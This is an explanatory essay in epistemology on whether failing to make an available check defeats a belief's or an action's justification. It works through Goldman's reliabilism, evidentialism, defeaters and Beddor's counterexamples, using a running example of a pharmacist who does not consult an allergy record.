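# When failing to make an available check undermines a belief or an action

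## What does it mean for a skipped check to defeat a justification?

In epistemology, a justified belief is one that a person reasonably or properly holds, whether or not it is true. People act on many beliefs that they could have checked but did not. Philosophers disagree about whether skipping the check removes the justification for the belief, the action, both or neither. The question also arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and can often look something up before acting on it.

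Here, a check is any step that could reveal that a belief is false or badly based. In an internal check, the believer uses only what she already has, for example by recalling a memory or drawing a conclusion. In an external check, she gathers new evidence, for example by looking up a record or asking someone. Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, made much the same distinction between collecting more evidence and 
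recalling old evidence or working out its implications.

Suppose a pharmacist is about to hand a regular customer his penicillin. She remembers that he has no allergy to it, because she asked him last year and clearly recalls his answer. She could check his record with one click on the screen beside her, but she hands over the drug without doing so.

Most people will feel that something went wrong there, particularly if the record turns out to list an allergy, but it is harder to say what went wrong.

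### Justified, right and blameless

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes justification in general terms as the right standing of an action, a person or an attitude by some standard. For beliefs, the standard has to do with knowledge, but philosophers disagree about what it is. Some say a belief is justified if it is likely to be true, while others ask whether the person formed it responsibly. The pharmacist didn't bother to look, which clearly counts against her on the second view but does not obviously do so on the first.

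Being justified is different from being right. Someone who guesses that the sky is blue has a true belief but no justification for it. A physicist of the late 1700s who had followed Newton's arguments, and whose colleagues all accepted them, was justified in believing a theory that Einstein would later correct. Likewise, if the customer developed his allergy this spring, the pharmacist's belief is false, but that alone does not show that she formed it badly. If she had never asked him and had just hoped for the best, she might still be right by luck. So even if the record agrees with her memory, that does not prove she was entitled to skip checking it.

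Being justified is also different from being blameless. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, describe a paranoid man who believes without evidence that someone is spying on him, because he has a craving for attention that he cannot control. He does not deserve blame for the belief, but it is still unjustified. Blame is an assessment of the person and depends partly on what he can control, whereas justification is an assessment of the belief. Likewise, if somebody drugs a pharmacist's coffee and the pharmacist becomes certain of a customer's medical history without any evidence, the pharmacist is blameless but the belief is unjustified.

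Philosophers disagree about how far to rely on this distinction. Some say that the victim of a perfect deception has an excellent excuse for her beliefs but no justification for them. Ballarini, in *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, doubts that they can support this by pointing to the contrast between justified and blameless conduct in morality. She also mentions a case much like the pharmacist's, in which a man sees a juice carton in the fridge and knows that his roommate tends to put empty cartons back. He doesn't check this one, and so fails to conclude that the house needs juice. Brian Weatherson finds something blameworthy in the man. Sanford Goldberg, discussing similar cases, holds that what such people should have known makes their beliefs unjustified. Only Goldberg's criticism is about justification, though the two are easy to confuse.

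### What a defeater is

A defeater is something that removes or weakens a justification that a belief would otherwise have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a person who adds a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" to their coffee, tastes it, and finds that the bowl held salt. The belief that the bowl held sugar was justified until that sip. The idea probably came from law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* recounts that H.L.A. Hart took the word "defeasible" from the law of property and applied it to contracts, which can have every required element and still be void because of fraud.

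Defeaters work in two main ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. For example, Mary believes there is a sheep in a field because she sees what looks like one, and then the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the belief's source is unreliable. For example, a visitor to a factory believes the widgets on the assembly line are red because they look red, and then the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor has lost his reason for thinking the widgets are red, even though he has no evidence that they are another colour.

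If the customer mentions that penicillin once gave him hives, the pharmacist has a rebutting defeater. If a colleague tells her, "You keep mixing him up with his brother", she has an undercutting one. The remark isn't evidence of an allergy, but it gives her reason to suspect that the conversation she remembers from last year was with his brother.

Defeat comes in degrees, and further information can undo it. A colleague known for teasing may lower the pharmacist's justification only a little. If the colleague then admits to having confused two other customers, her justification is restored. Philosophers therefore distinguish prima facie justification, which a belief has before defeaters are considered, from the justification that remains after all of them are considered. The pharmacist's clear memory gives her prima facie justification, but whether she remains justified depends on what defeaters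 there are and whether anything undoes them.

A skipped check does not fit easily into that count. Somebody heard the owner's remark and the superintendent's explanation, but in the basic case the pharmacist has heard nothing, and the complaint is that she did not check. Her omission can defeat her justification only if it kept her from using a defeater she already had, or if a defeater she never had can count against her.

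### Two theories of justification

Which of these is possible depends in part on what makes a belief justified to begin with, and two theories dominate this debate.

Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified when the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman, its best-known defender, counted perception, memory and good reasoning as reliable, and wishful thinking and guesswork as unreliable. The process need not be perfect, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that well over half of the beliefs it yields should be true.

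Evidentialism is the theory that justification depends only on how well a belief fits the evidence the person has at the time. Feldman and Conee, who gave it its standard statement, use the example of whether the number of ducks in the world is even. The evidence is equally balanced, so the justified attitude is to suspend judgment. On this view, it doesn't matter how the person got her evidence or whether she failed to collect more that was available.

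The two theories agree that the pharmacist's belief is well supported if we set defeaters aside. Goldman held that distinct memories are more reliable than hazy ones and that beliefs based on them are better justified, and the pharmacist's memory is distinct. For an evidentialist, her clear recollection of the customer's answer is good evidence that he has no allergy. Under both theories, a vague feeling that he was "probably fine with penicillin" would support the belief much less.

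### Three failures that look alike

"She should have checked" can describe at least three different failures. In each, one click on the record would have shown the pharmacist whether the customer had an allergy, which is perhaps why people confuse them. They differ in what she already had to go on when she didn't click.

*She does not think through evidence she has.* Suppose that in the winter the pharmacist filled a prescription for the same customer, for an antibiotic that she knows his doctor prescribes only to patients who cannot take penicillin. She remembers the prescription and knows the doctor's habit, but she never connects them. She skipped an internal check that would have taken only a moment's thought. An evidentialist can fault her belief directly because it does not fit all her evidence, at least if a memory she is not currently thinking about counts as evidence she has.

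That proviso matters. In a case retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann imagines a man called Chuck, whose strange disorder makes him think that whatever people tell him between 4:15 and 4:30 in the afternoon is unreliable. An alarm wakes Chuck at 4:20, and workmen outside tell him that they have come to repair his water line. He believes them, though he would have distrusted them had he reflected on the time. Bergmann concludes that Chuck nonetheless knows what the workmen are doing, so a defeater that a person would notice only on reflection need not destroy knowledge. The case does little to defend the pharmacist, because the evidence she left unused is good, whereas Chuck's unused doubt is a delusion.

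*She ignores a warning.* Now suppose the colleague has told her about the brother, and she ignores the warning despite having every reason to trust the colleague. Suppose too that the colleague is mistaken and she remembers the right man. Goldman describes a case with the same structure, in which Jones's parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed pseudo-memories of that time. Jones has excellent reason to trust them, but he goes on believing his memories, which are in fact genuine. Goldman judges these beliefs unjustified even though the memories are accurate, and few would disagree. The same is true of the pharmacist's belief.

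Here too the failure is primarily internal. She can respond properly without touching the computer, simply by giving the warning its due weight and ceasing to be sure. The purpose of clicking is to regain the justification that the warning defeated.

It matters whether a warning reaches the person. Hilary Kornblith described a headstrong young physicist, obsessed with his own success, who fails even to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection to his paper. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that this depends on what the physicist noticed. If he is aware that the colleague is objecting, he has some evidence against his theory, and his belief may no longer be justified. If he was so absorbed in admiring his paper that he noticed nothing, his evidence hasn't changed, and his belief is still justified if it was before. They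 allow that he may be unpleasant and lack intellectual integrity, but they take that to be a judgment of his character.

In the basic case, she does not gather new evidence. Nobody has warned her of an allergy, and she remembers nothing that points to one. But a hospital added one to the record last week, and she did not look. The check she skipped is external because the fact that counts against her belief is in the record and not in her memory.

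Philosophers have long used such cases to test claims about knowledge. In one of Gilbert Harman's, your friend Donald has gone to Italy for the summer, but as a trick he arranges for you to receive letters from him, postmarked San Francisco, claiming to be there. The letters are in your pile of mail, unopened. Some would say that because they are so close by, you do not know that Donald is in Italy. That claim is about knowledge, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fact outside a person's perspective can keep a justified true belief from being knowledge without making the belief unjustified.

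Philosophers disagree about whether a skipped check can ever do more than that. Feldman and Conee say it can't, since in their view justified beliefs can result from irresponsible inquiry. Goldman wanted available but unused processes to count against a belief, but he was reluctant to include gathering new evidence among them, since a belief can sometimes be justified even though further investigation would have changed the person's mind. Richard Swinburne (2011), in *Evidence*, supplies terms for a middle position. A belief is synchronically justified if it has good grounds at the time, and diachronically justified if it also results from proper practices in the past, such as adequate investigation. The pharmacist's belief has good grounds but may well not result from adequate investigation. This distinction explains how sensible people can disagree about the pharmacist, though it doesn't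 settle which kind of justification matters.

### The belief and the act

Handing over the drug should be assessed separately from the pharmacist's belief that it is safe. Suppose a colleague asks her, out of curiosity, whether the customer is allergic to penicillin. She answers "No" from memory, and nobody would expect her to open the record first. A minute later she gives the customer penicillin, again from memory, and now her failure to open the record looks negligent. Her belief and her grounds for it were the same both times, but a mistake would do more harm the second time.

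In their *Introduction* to a collection on knowledge and practical stakes, McGrath and Kim give the example of a diner with a shellfish allergy. Even if the diner is highly confident that a dish contains no shellfish, that is not enough to order it. If being justified just means having good evidence, a justified belief that the dish contains no shellfish may not be enough either.

An act can also be justified when the belief behind it is not. Suppose the pharmacist is instead at a remote clinic, where a stranger is dying of an infection that only penicillin can stop. There are no records and nobody to ask. She believes he is not allergic because she cannot bear to think otherwise. This is wishful thinking, so neither a reliabilist nor an evidentialist would call the belief justified. She should still give him the drug, because a small chance of a bad reaction is better than near-certain death.

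Feldman and Conee accept this separation. They grant that vicious beliefs that lead to vicious acts can be justified as beliefs, and they say their theory has no implications about what a person must do to pursue the truth rationally. Opening a record might be part of that pursuit, so an evidentialist can consistently hold that the pharmacist should have done so, that she was wrong to hand over the drug, and that her belief was justified throughout.

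Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Do Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know?*, connect the two verdicts more closely. They defend the principle that if a belief is justified, the person is warranted in acting on it. If they are right, and the pharmacist was not warranted in handing over the penicillin unchecked, then she was not justified in believing that the customer had no allergy, however clear her memory. That would be surprising, given how good the same memory seemed when nothing depended on the question, and it needs its own argument. The principle also does not imply that a belief is justified whenever the person is right to act as she does. The pharmacist in the remote clinic was right to give the drug, but that did not make her belief any better justified.

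## What did Goldman say about reliable processes that were available but not used?

For most of *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman holds that whether a belief is justified depends on its history, which doesn't include processes the person never used. In the last part of the paper, the case of Jones leads him to decide that unused processes matter too. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to believe, tell him that his memories of being seven are false. The memories are in fact genuine, and Jones goes on trusting them.

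On Goldman's theory up to this point, whether a belief is justified depends only on the processes that produced and sustained it. Jones perceived the events properly and retained them through ordinary memory, and both processes are reliable. His beliefs are therefore justified on this theory, although Goldman thinks they plainly are not. The parents' testimony makes no difference to the result because it did nothing to produce or sustain the beliefs.

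A later paper, *Reliabilism and Defeat*, credits Goldman with recognising this difficulty. It reports that some epistemologists have responded by rejecting or seriously modifying reliabilism, while others have concluded that defeat is impossible or less common than people assume. Goldman kept his verdict on Jones and modified the theory.

### Requiring a belief about the belief

Goldman considers and rejects principles (7), (8) and (9), which are based on the idea that Jones's memories are unjustified because he has no right to think they come from a reliable source.

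Goldman wants to explain justification without using terms that already presuppose it, such as "justified", "has good grounds" or "knows", though he may use "believes", "true" and "causes". This constraint rules out the easiest version of his theory. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, compares this kind of aim to reducing temperature to average kinetic energy, which showed how one part of the world depends on another. Goldman's theory has base clauses, which say how beliefs become justified in the first place, and recursive clauses, which say how justified beliefs give rise to others. Only the recursive clauses may use the word "justified" in their conditions.

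Under principle (7), a belief is justified if a reliable process causes it and the person justifiably believes this. This gives the right result for Jones, since after what his parents told him he can hardly be justified in thinking that his memory of that year is reliable. But (7) is meant as a base clause, which is not allowed to contain "justifiably". It also leads to a regress. To decide whether Jones's belief about his memory is justified, we would have to apply (7) to it, which would require a further justified belief about what caused that belief, and so on without end.

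Principle (8) drops the word "justifiably", so the person need only believe that a reliable process caused his belief. Jones can easily meet that condition, since someone stubborn enough to keep believing his memories may also believe they are reliable. (8) would then count his memory beliefs as justified.

Principle (9) adds that a reliable process must also have caused this second belief. Goldman objects that animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, so (9) would imply that none of their beliefs are justified. He also questions the reasoning behind (9). The reason for replacing the original theory was that a reliable cause had turned out not to be enough to justify a belief. If so, a reliable cause is not enough to justify a belief about one's memory either, and a belief that lacks justification cannot justify another. This second objection is more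 damaging because it would still apply if we required a third or fourth reliably caused belief.

### What principle (10) requires

According to Goldman, Jones has strong evidence against his memories and would stop believing them if he used it properly. Using evidence properly is itself a good belief-forming process, so Jones's fault is that he failed to use a process that he "could and should have used". Goldman can describe this omission without requiring anyone to hold beliefs about the origins of their beliefs.

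The resulting principle can be put as follows.

> (10) A person's belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and she had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that, had she used it as well, would have led her not to hold the belief.

The first condition is the old theory. The pharmacist's clear memory of the customer's answer meets it, but a guess about his allergies would not, whatever other processes were available to her.

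Some processes start from beliefs and can't be expected to produce true beliefs from false ones. Good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion, and a good memory preserves mistakes. Goldman therefore calls such a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. One of Beddor's examples is believing the conjunction of one's other beliefs, which is true if they all are.

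Jones's case depends on this phrase. The reasoning he neglected would have started from a false story about amnesia and ended in doubt about accurate memories. It would still have been good reasoning, and under (10) that is enough to count against him. When a conditionally reliable process justifies a belief, Goldman also requires that the beliefs it starts from be justified. He doesn't repeat this requirement for the unused process in (10), though he says he is leaving out details. The omission would matter for someone like Chuck. On a literal reading of (10), his delusion about what people tell him in the late afternoon could make his justified belief about the workmen unjustified.

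The unused process must also be available. Jones has one available because he heard the story, remembers it and can weigh it. A toddler who cannot reason about whether her memory is reliable does not have that process available, so her ordinary beliefs can be justified under (10) but not under (9). Goldman admits that the word "available" is vague.

Finally, the process must be one that would have led the person not to hold the belief, though it need not have led her to believe the opposite. Jones's parents gave him a reason to distrust his childhood memories but no reason to think that the events never happened, and the proper response was to suspend judgment. So (10) covers undercutting defeaters as well as rebutting ones.

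### The cost to Jones, and a flaw in the wording

Goldman concedes that Jones would have been worse off if he had done what he should have done, because he would have given up some true beliefs and suspended judgment instead. But Goldman replies that Jones couldn't have known this.

That answer is a little at odds with the rest of the paper. Goldman holds that a person may be unable to tell whether his own belief is justified, so it is surprising that what Jones could have known should matter here. A reliabilist could give the better answer that people who take account of trustworthy testimony against their beliefs will generally hold fewer false ones, and that Jones happens to be an exception. This explains, without appealing to how things looked to Jones, why he should have used the process.

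Goldman also finds a technical flaw in (10). The principle depends on what would have happened if the person had used the extra process in addition to the original one. But Goldman defines a process as something that turns certain inputs into certain outputs, and the output of Jones's remembering is the belief that the events took place. If weighing his parents' story had led Jones to suspend judgment, he would not have formed that belief. He would therefore not have used the original process, so he could not have used both.

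Goldman thinks the basic idea is clear enough and does not try to fix the wording. One possible fix is to compare what Jones did with a single larger process, in which he seems to remember something and then decides whether to believe it given what his parents said. We could then ask what he would have believed if he had used the larger process, without assuming that memory alone had already determined his belief.

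### From a sufficient condition to a definition of defeat

Principle (10) gives only a sufficient condition for justification, so the fact that Jones's beliefs fail it doesn't show that they are unjustified. To conclude that they are, as Goldman wants to, we have to add that nothing else justifies them. He can add this because he intends his theories to end with a closure clause, which says that no beliefs are justified except those that the other clauses cover.

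Later writers turned the condition into an account of defeat. In *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, Beddor (2015) calls this the "Alternative Reliable Process Account", or ARP, and describes it as the standard process reliabilist analysis. On this account, a belief is defeated if and only if the person had available a reliable or conditionally reliable process that would have led her not to hold the belief, had she used it in addition to the process she actually used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats Goldman's 1979 proposal as an account of defeat.

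The change makes the idea much easier to attack. To refute (10) on its own, a critic must find a belief that meets its conditions but is unjustified. A critic can also attack the definition with a case in which an available process would have changed the person's mind but her belief is still justified. Beddor argues that counterexamples refute the definition.

Goldman's diagnosis was that Jones could and should have used his evidence, but (10) covers only what was available to him, which corresponds to "could". Goldman could not easily have added "should" to the principle, since he wanted to explain justification without assuming standards for what people ought to believe. Yet without it the principle covers too much. A person could do many things that would change her mind, and it isn't plausible that she ought to do all of them.

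### Why opening the record does not count

Goldman sees this problem and deals with it by limiting which processes count, including internal checks but not external ones.

The pharmacist's belief fails (10) if she never connects the winter prescription with the doctor's habit, because connecting them would have made her doubt it. It also fails if she has ignored her colleague's warning. But if nobody has warned her and she remembers nothing that points to an allergy, thinking would not have changed her mind. Only opening the record would have, and that is gathering new evidence. So on Goldman's account her belief is not defeated, even if the record lists an allergy.

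Without the exclusion, her justification would depend on what the record happened to contain. Suppose two pharmacists have equally clear memories of equally clear answers, and neither opens the record. The first pharmacist's record matches her memory, but a hospital added an allergy to the second's last week. Only the second would have changed her mind by looking, so only the first one's belief would count as justified under (10). Yet they remembered equally well and were equally careless, if they were careless at all.

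Goldman's stated argument is weaker than this. He says that a belief can *sometimes* remain justified even though the believer failed to investigate further. This is surely right, but it shows only that skipping some external checks is harmless, and he goes on to set aside all external checks. One could accept his point and still hold that a check as easy as a single click ought to count.

An earlier passage in the paper offers better support. Goldman restricts belief-forming processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the person's nervous system, because justification seems to depend on how well someone deals with the information that reaches her. Opening a record brings in new information, whereas recalling a prescription and drawing the obvious conclusion uses information she already has. If justification is only a matter of how people handle their information, it makes sense to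 leave out the click. But someone who faults the pharmacist's belief because she didn't look will dispute that view of justification.

### What a person would be justified in believing

The word "available" appears again in principle (11), which concerns a different use of "justified". If someone who hasn't decided whether it will rain asks for advice, we may tell her that she would be justified in believing that it will. Goldman calls this *ex ante* justification, and contrasts it with the *ex post* justification of beliefs that people actually hold. He notes that Roderick Firth drew a similar distinction. In a passage that *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology* quotes, Firth points out that a belief may be warranted in one respect even though we can be criticized for holding it, for example because we didn't consider enough of the relevant evidence.

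Under (11), a person is *ex ante* justified in believing a claim if and only if a reliable operation is available to her such that, if she applied it to her total cognitive state at the time, she would very soon believe the claim and that belief would be *ex post* justified. Her total cognitive state includes her memories, beliefs and current experiences.

The pharmacist who fails to connect the winter prescription with the doctor's habit shows how the two principles fit together. Her belief that the customer has no allergy does not meet (10), because she could have drawn that inference but did not. Under (11), the same available inference gives her *ex ante* justification for believing that he cannot take penicillin, though the thought has not crossed her mind.

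Goldman worded (11) more carefully than (10) by requiring the operation to work more or less immediately on the cognitive state that the person is already in. That rules out a trip to the archives. It also rules out the click, because the allergy in the record is not yet part of the pharmacist's cognitive state. For (10), Goldman has to exclude such things in a separate comment.

### The rules of 1986 and Norman the clairvoyant

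Goldman revised the theory in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). As Alston explains in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, a belief is now justified if and only if a right system of rules permits it. The rules permit certain mental processes, and a system is right if the processes it permits yield a high enough proportion of true beliefs, so justification still depends on reliability. Goldman tentatively requires a proportion above half but gives no exact figure. He measures it in circumstances that fit our general beliefs about the actual world.

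Goldman adds a condition to deal with people like Jones. *Propositions for Justification*, a set of teaching slides, gives the fuller version, which requires that the person's cognitive state at the time not undermine the permission. According to Alston, a person's permission can be undermined if she is permitted to believe that her belief is not permitted, or if she actually believes this. Given his parents' testimony, Jones is presumably permitted to believe that the rules do not allow him to trust his memories from that year. He then loses his permission to trust them, even if he does not draw that conclusion himself.

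This version avoids the technical flaw in (10) because it doesn't depend on what would have happened if Jones had used two processes at once. It also excludes new evidence. An allergy that appears only in the record is not part of the pharmacist's cognitive state, so it cannot undermine anything. But this version still depends on what is available, because saying that someone is permitted to believe something she does not believe is a claim about *ex ante* justification, which under (11) depends on which operations are available to her.

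Alston objects to the talk of permission because rules that permit or forbid a belief seem to presuppose that we can choose whether to hold it, and mostly we cannot. He compares belief to blood pressure. It would be ridiculous to forbid someone to have a certain blood pressure at a given moment, although we can sensibly ask her to take steps to lower it. He would replace the rules with principles that evaluate beliefs as good or bad, and thinks the rest of the theory can stay as it is.

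His point applies to skipped checks because the pharmacist cannot decide to stop believing that the customer has no allergy, but she can decide to think back over his prescriptions or open the record. If "should" applies only to what people can control, then "she should have checked" is easier to defend than "she should not have believed it", and inferring the second from the first needs an argument.

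Goldman applies the new condition to a case from Laurence BonJour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. No image or experience comes with the belief. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it.

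Goldman replies that the belief starts out justified but that Norman's own cognitive state undermines it. He thinks Norman ought to have reasoned roughly as follows. If he were clairvoyant, he would have found himself believing things he couldn't account for, and other reliable sources would usually have confirmed them. This hasn't happened, so he apparently has no such power. Since Norman ought to reason this way, he is *ex ante* justified in believing that he has no reliable clairvoyance, and this undermines his belief about the President.

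So Norman, like Jones, has skipped an internal check, but the evidence he neglected is the lack of any sign that he is clairvoyant. BonJour's description doesn't settle how strong that evidence is. If Norman has had dozens of these convictions and never looked into any of them, he will have no confirmations whether or not he is clairvoyant, so the lack of them is only weak evidence against the power. If this is his first, he has gone his whole life without any sign of the power, and Goldman's reasoning is much stronger.

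Matthias Steup objected more generally to replies of this sort. Goldman wanted to explain justification by the reliability of processes, but to deal with Norman he has to invoke a process of taking account of missing evidence. Steup suspects that this tacitly relies on evidentialism. A reliabilist can answer that taking account of evidence is a process like any other, and that it matters to justification because it is reliable. That answer works only if we can say which processes count as responding properly to evidence without already relying on a notion of good evidence.

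Goldman later tried other ways of dealing with Norman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested in 1992 that ordinary people carry mental lists of belief-forming processes they regard as reliable or unreliable, and judge particular beliefs by these lists. Norman's clairvoyance resembles powers on most people's unreliable list, so they call his belief unjustified even when told that his power works. Lyons, in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability*, describes a still later proposal in which Goldman combines reliabilism with evidentialism and requires the person to have some evidence as well as a reliable process.

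Lyons agrees that some beliefs need evidence, but he doubts that just any experience will do. He imagines that surgeons have secretly given a man a reliable temperature sense, which works through a sound in his head that rises and falls in pitch with the temperature. The man has the experience of hearing the sound, but no reason to think it has anything to do with the temperature. Lyons judges the man's beliefs about the temperature unjustified, and thinks he lacks a justified belief connecting the sound to the temperature.

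In these later treatments, Norman's belief is unjustified because of where it came from or what it lacks, and what he failed to think through no longer matters. These treatments help much less with Jones, because memory is on everybody's approved list and his recollections give him some evidence. The testimony that he heard and did not use is still what counts against him.

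## Is it enough that a reliable process would have changed the person's mind?

ARP, the standard reliabilist definition of defeat, combines two claims, which Beddor calls Sufficiency and Necessity. According to Sufficiency, a belief is defeated if the person has a reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. According to Necessity, a belief is defeated only if she has such a process. Beddor argues that both claims are false.

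If he is right, reliabilists need another way to explain why Jones's beliefs are unjustified. To meet Goldman's constraint, that explanation must not rely on terms such as "evidence" or "good reason."

### Changing one's mind for no good reason

Jonathan Kvanvig proposed a counterexample to Sufficiency in 2007. Suppose you know something, but a competent person disagrees with you. You could have asked this person and believed the answer. That process is reliable, since competent people are usually right, and it would have changed your mind. Sufficiency therefore seems to imply that your belief is defeated, even though the two of you never discussed it.

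Beddor finds this unconvincing because Goldman had excluded the gathering of new evidence. Asking somebody is an external check, so it isn't among the processes that count. But the exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Goldman's later apparent agreement with Kornblith, in 1992, that the young physicist who doesn't hear his colleague's objection has an unjustified belief. The physicist would have had to listen to the objection to take account of it, and listening would have given him new information.

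Beddor's own counterexample, Thinking About Unger, uses only an internal process. Harry sees a tree in front of him and believes that it is there. He can also accurately predict, for any situation, what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised someone to believe in 1975, when Unger was a sceptic. Harry admires the Unger of that year so much that whenever he realises that Unger would advise him to suspend judgment, he feels chagrined and does so. If Harry had used this ability, which Beddor calls the Unger Predictor, he would have stopped believing that there was a tree. But he isn't thinking about Unger, and he hasn't had a sceptical thought in a very long time.

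The Unger Predictor is reliable because its predictions are true, and it is internal because Harry needs no new information to use it. It is also available and would have changed his mind. Sufficiency therefore implies that his belief about the tree is defeated. That is very hard to accept, since he is looking straight at a tree and has no reason to doubt that it is one.

The problem may be that the Unger Predictor affects Harry's belief only indirectly. Beddor considers two repairs that would exclude it for this reason. ARP* requires that the extra process would have led *directly* to the person's not holding the belief. The Unger Predictor directly produces only a belief about Unger's advice, and Harry's doubts about the tree come afterwards. ARP** requires instead that the output of the process be an attitude to the claim in question, and the Unger Predictor's output is about Unger, not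 trees.

Neither repair works, because we can describe a larger process in which Harry predicts Unger's advice and then follows it. This process, the Unger Emulator, leads directly to suspending judgment about the tree, and suspending judgment is an attitude to the claim that there is a tree. The process is also reliable in the sense that it never produces a false belief, since it produces no beliefs. One could object that it is therefore not a belief-forming process, or that a reliable process has to find truths as well as avoid errors.

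To meet this objection, Beddor invents Shmunger, an epistemologist who has many true beliefs about mathematics, physics and history and is a sceptic only about trees. Harry's twin, Larry, can predict what Shmunger would advise him to believe in any situation, and he follows the advice whenever he makes such a prediction. This process gives him many beliefs, all of them true. Larry sees a tree and, since he isn't thinking about Shmunger, believes it is there. Had he used the process, it would have led him directly to suspend judgment about the tree. Both repaired versions of ARP therefore imply that his belief is defeated, when it plainly isn't.

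Another repair is to require the extra process to be reliable about matters related to the belief. This would exclude Larry's process, which never leads him to the truth about whether a tree is present. But Shmunger might be a sceptic only about birches seen from a certain angle and reliable about all other trees. To exclude her advice then, we would have to define the related matters so narrowly that we would also exclude ordinary warnings. For example, the pharmacist's colleague is generally trustworthy but happens to be wrong about which brother she spoke to. The colleague isn't reliable about that particular question, yet the warning defeats the pharmacist's belief.

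These cases are possible because ARP covers anything that would change the person's mind, whether or not it would reveal a fault in the belief. Harry would learn nothing about the tree or his eyesight by thinking about Unger, so doing that isn't really a check on his belief. Jones, however, would have had grounds for doubt if he had thought about his parents' story.

### A warning that the person cannot accept

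Beddor argues against Necessity with a case called Job Opening. Masha, who is usually reliable, tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening in the fall, and he believes her. Later Victor, the head of the department, tells Clarence that the department has cancelled the search because of budget constraints, but Clarence still expects the opening. He has no good reason to distrust Victor, but he hates him so deeply that he disbelieves everything Victor says, and no amount of reflection would change this.

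Victor's testimony seems to defeat Clarence's belief just as the parents' testimony defeats Jones's. Jones could have taken his parents' story seriously, but Clarence has no available process that would lead him to believe Victor. Clarence may have a general process of believing what people tell him, even if he can't apply it to Victor. But Necessity is met only if using this process would have made him give up his belief, and the only other testimony he has about the job is Masha's, which gave him that belief.

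A defender of ARP could count external checks as available after all. Clarence can ask other people about the job, and they would presumably tell him that the department had cancelled the search. But his belief still seems unjustified even if his enquiries would have turned up nothing. Also, if asking people counts as an available process, Kvanvig's case becomes a real counterexample, because any reliable acquaintance who disagrees with you will defeat your belief.

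So if "available" covers only internal processes, ARP wrongly implies that Clarence's belief is undefeated. But if it also covers asking around, ARP wrongly implies that people lose their justification when nobody has given them any reason for doubt. For example, even an allergy known only to the customer's aunt would defeat the pharmacist's belief, if the pharmacist could have telephoned her.

Beddor later suggested in *Reasons for Reliabilism* that rewording ARP would deal with Clarence. A glass packed in foam is still disposed to break when struck, even though the foam protects it. Similarly, Clarence may have a general process of trusting testimony that is disposed to make him give up his belief when he hears Victor, even though his hatred blocks it. ARP would cover him if it required only this disposition. In his 2026 book, Beddor adds that if Clarence truly cannot respond to Victor's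 testimony, we should question whether it defeats his belief, because people are not obliged to do what they cannot do.

The point about obligation is less persuasive. Feldman and Conee's paranoid man couldn't help his belief either, and that excused him without making the belief justified. Clarence's inability may excuse him in the same way. It would be odd if counterevidence didn't count against a belief just because the person couldn't overcome his prejudice.

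### A warning that somebody else corrects

ARP also has trouble when one defeater defeats another. In Beddor's Double Testimony, Dina sees a sculpture in an exhibition and believes it is red. Steph, a member of the museum staff, tells her the sculpture is white but lit by disguised red lights, which defeats her belief. Cora, the curator, then tells her that Steph is confusing this exhibit with another. Dina regains at least some of her justification.

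ARP implies that her belief is still defeated. Steph is generally reliable, so believing her is still a reliable process, and Dina could still use it. If she did, she would stop believing that the sculpture is red. The trouble is that ARP requires only that *some* available process would have changed her mind. Cora's remark gives Dina another process but leaves the first one available.

Asking instead what Dina would believe if she took account of everything she had heard amounts to asking how she would respond to all her evidence, and ARP was supposed to explain defeat without appealing to evidence. In *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons say that ARP is plausible only if it is about prima facie defeat, which further information can undo. A reliabilist who reads it that way still needs to explain when further information undoes a defeater.

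A related difficulty, which Richard Fumerton pointed out in 1988, is that reasoning needs starting points, and we have to decide whether those used in the extra process must be justified. Suppose Lori believes, for no good reason, that red lights are shining on a wall, but still believes that the wall is red because it looks red. If unjustified starting points count, her baseless belief about the lights defeats her well-supported belief about the wall. Some philosophers accept this, but Beddor thinks that she should give up the belief about the lights instead. If only justified starting points count, the explanation is circular, because ARP explains defeat in terms of justification, while reliabilism explains justification partly in terms of the absence of defeat.

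### Adding "should"

What Beddor calls Normative ARP adds the "should" that ARP leaves out. On this version, a belief is defeated if and only if the person could and should have used another reliable process that would have led her not to hold it. Harry had no good reason to think about Unger, so it isn't true that he should have done so, and his belief remains justified.

The "should" in Normative ARP cannot be moral or practical. Otherwise, if Harry had promised a friend to think about Unger every morning, breaking the promise could make his belief about the tree unjustified. It has to mean what someone should do as a believer, and Normative ARP does not explain what that is. The principle implies that a check nobody had a reason to make defeats nothing, but only because we have already decided that nobody should have made it. To apply it to the pharmacist, we would first have to know whether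 she should have thought harder or looked at the record, which is the question we wanted a theory of defeat to help answer.

Graham and Lyons think that Beddor's cases reveal a flaw in ARP. It depends on what the person would have believed, and she may react irrationally to the output of a good process. They therefore ask what the available processes give her a *warrant* to believe, where a warrant is prima facie justification for a belief, whether or not she holds it. Her belief has a defeater if she has a warrant to think that it is false or that her warrants for it are inadequate. The Unger Predictor gives Harry a warrant for a belief about Unger's advice, but not for thinking that there is no tree or that his eyes are deceiving him.

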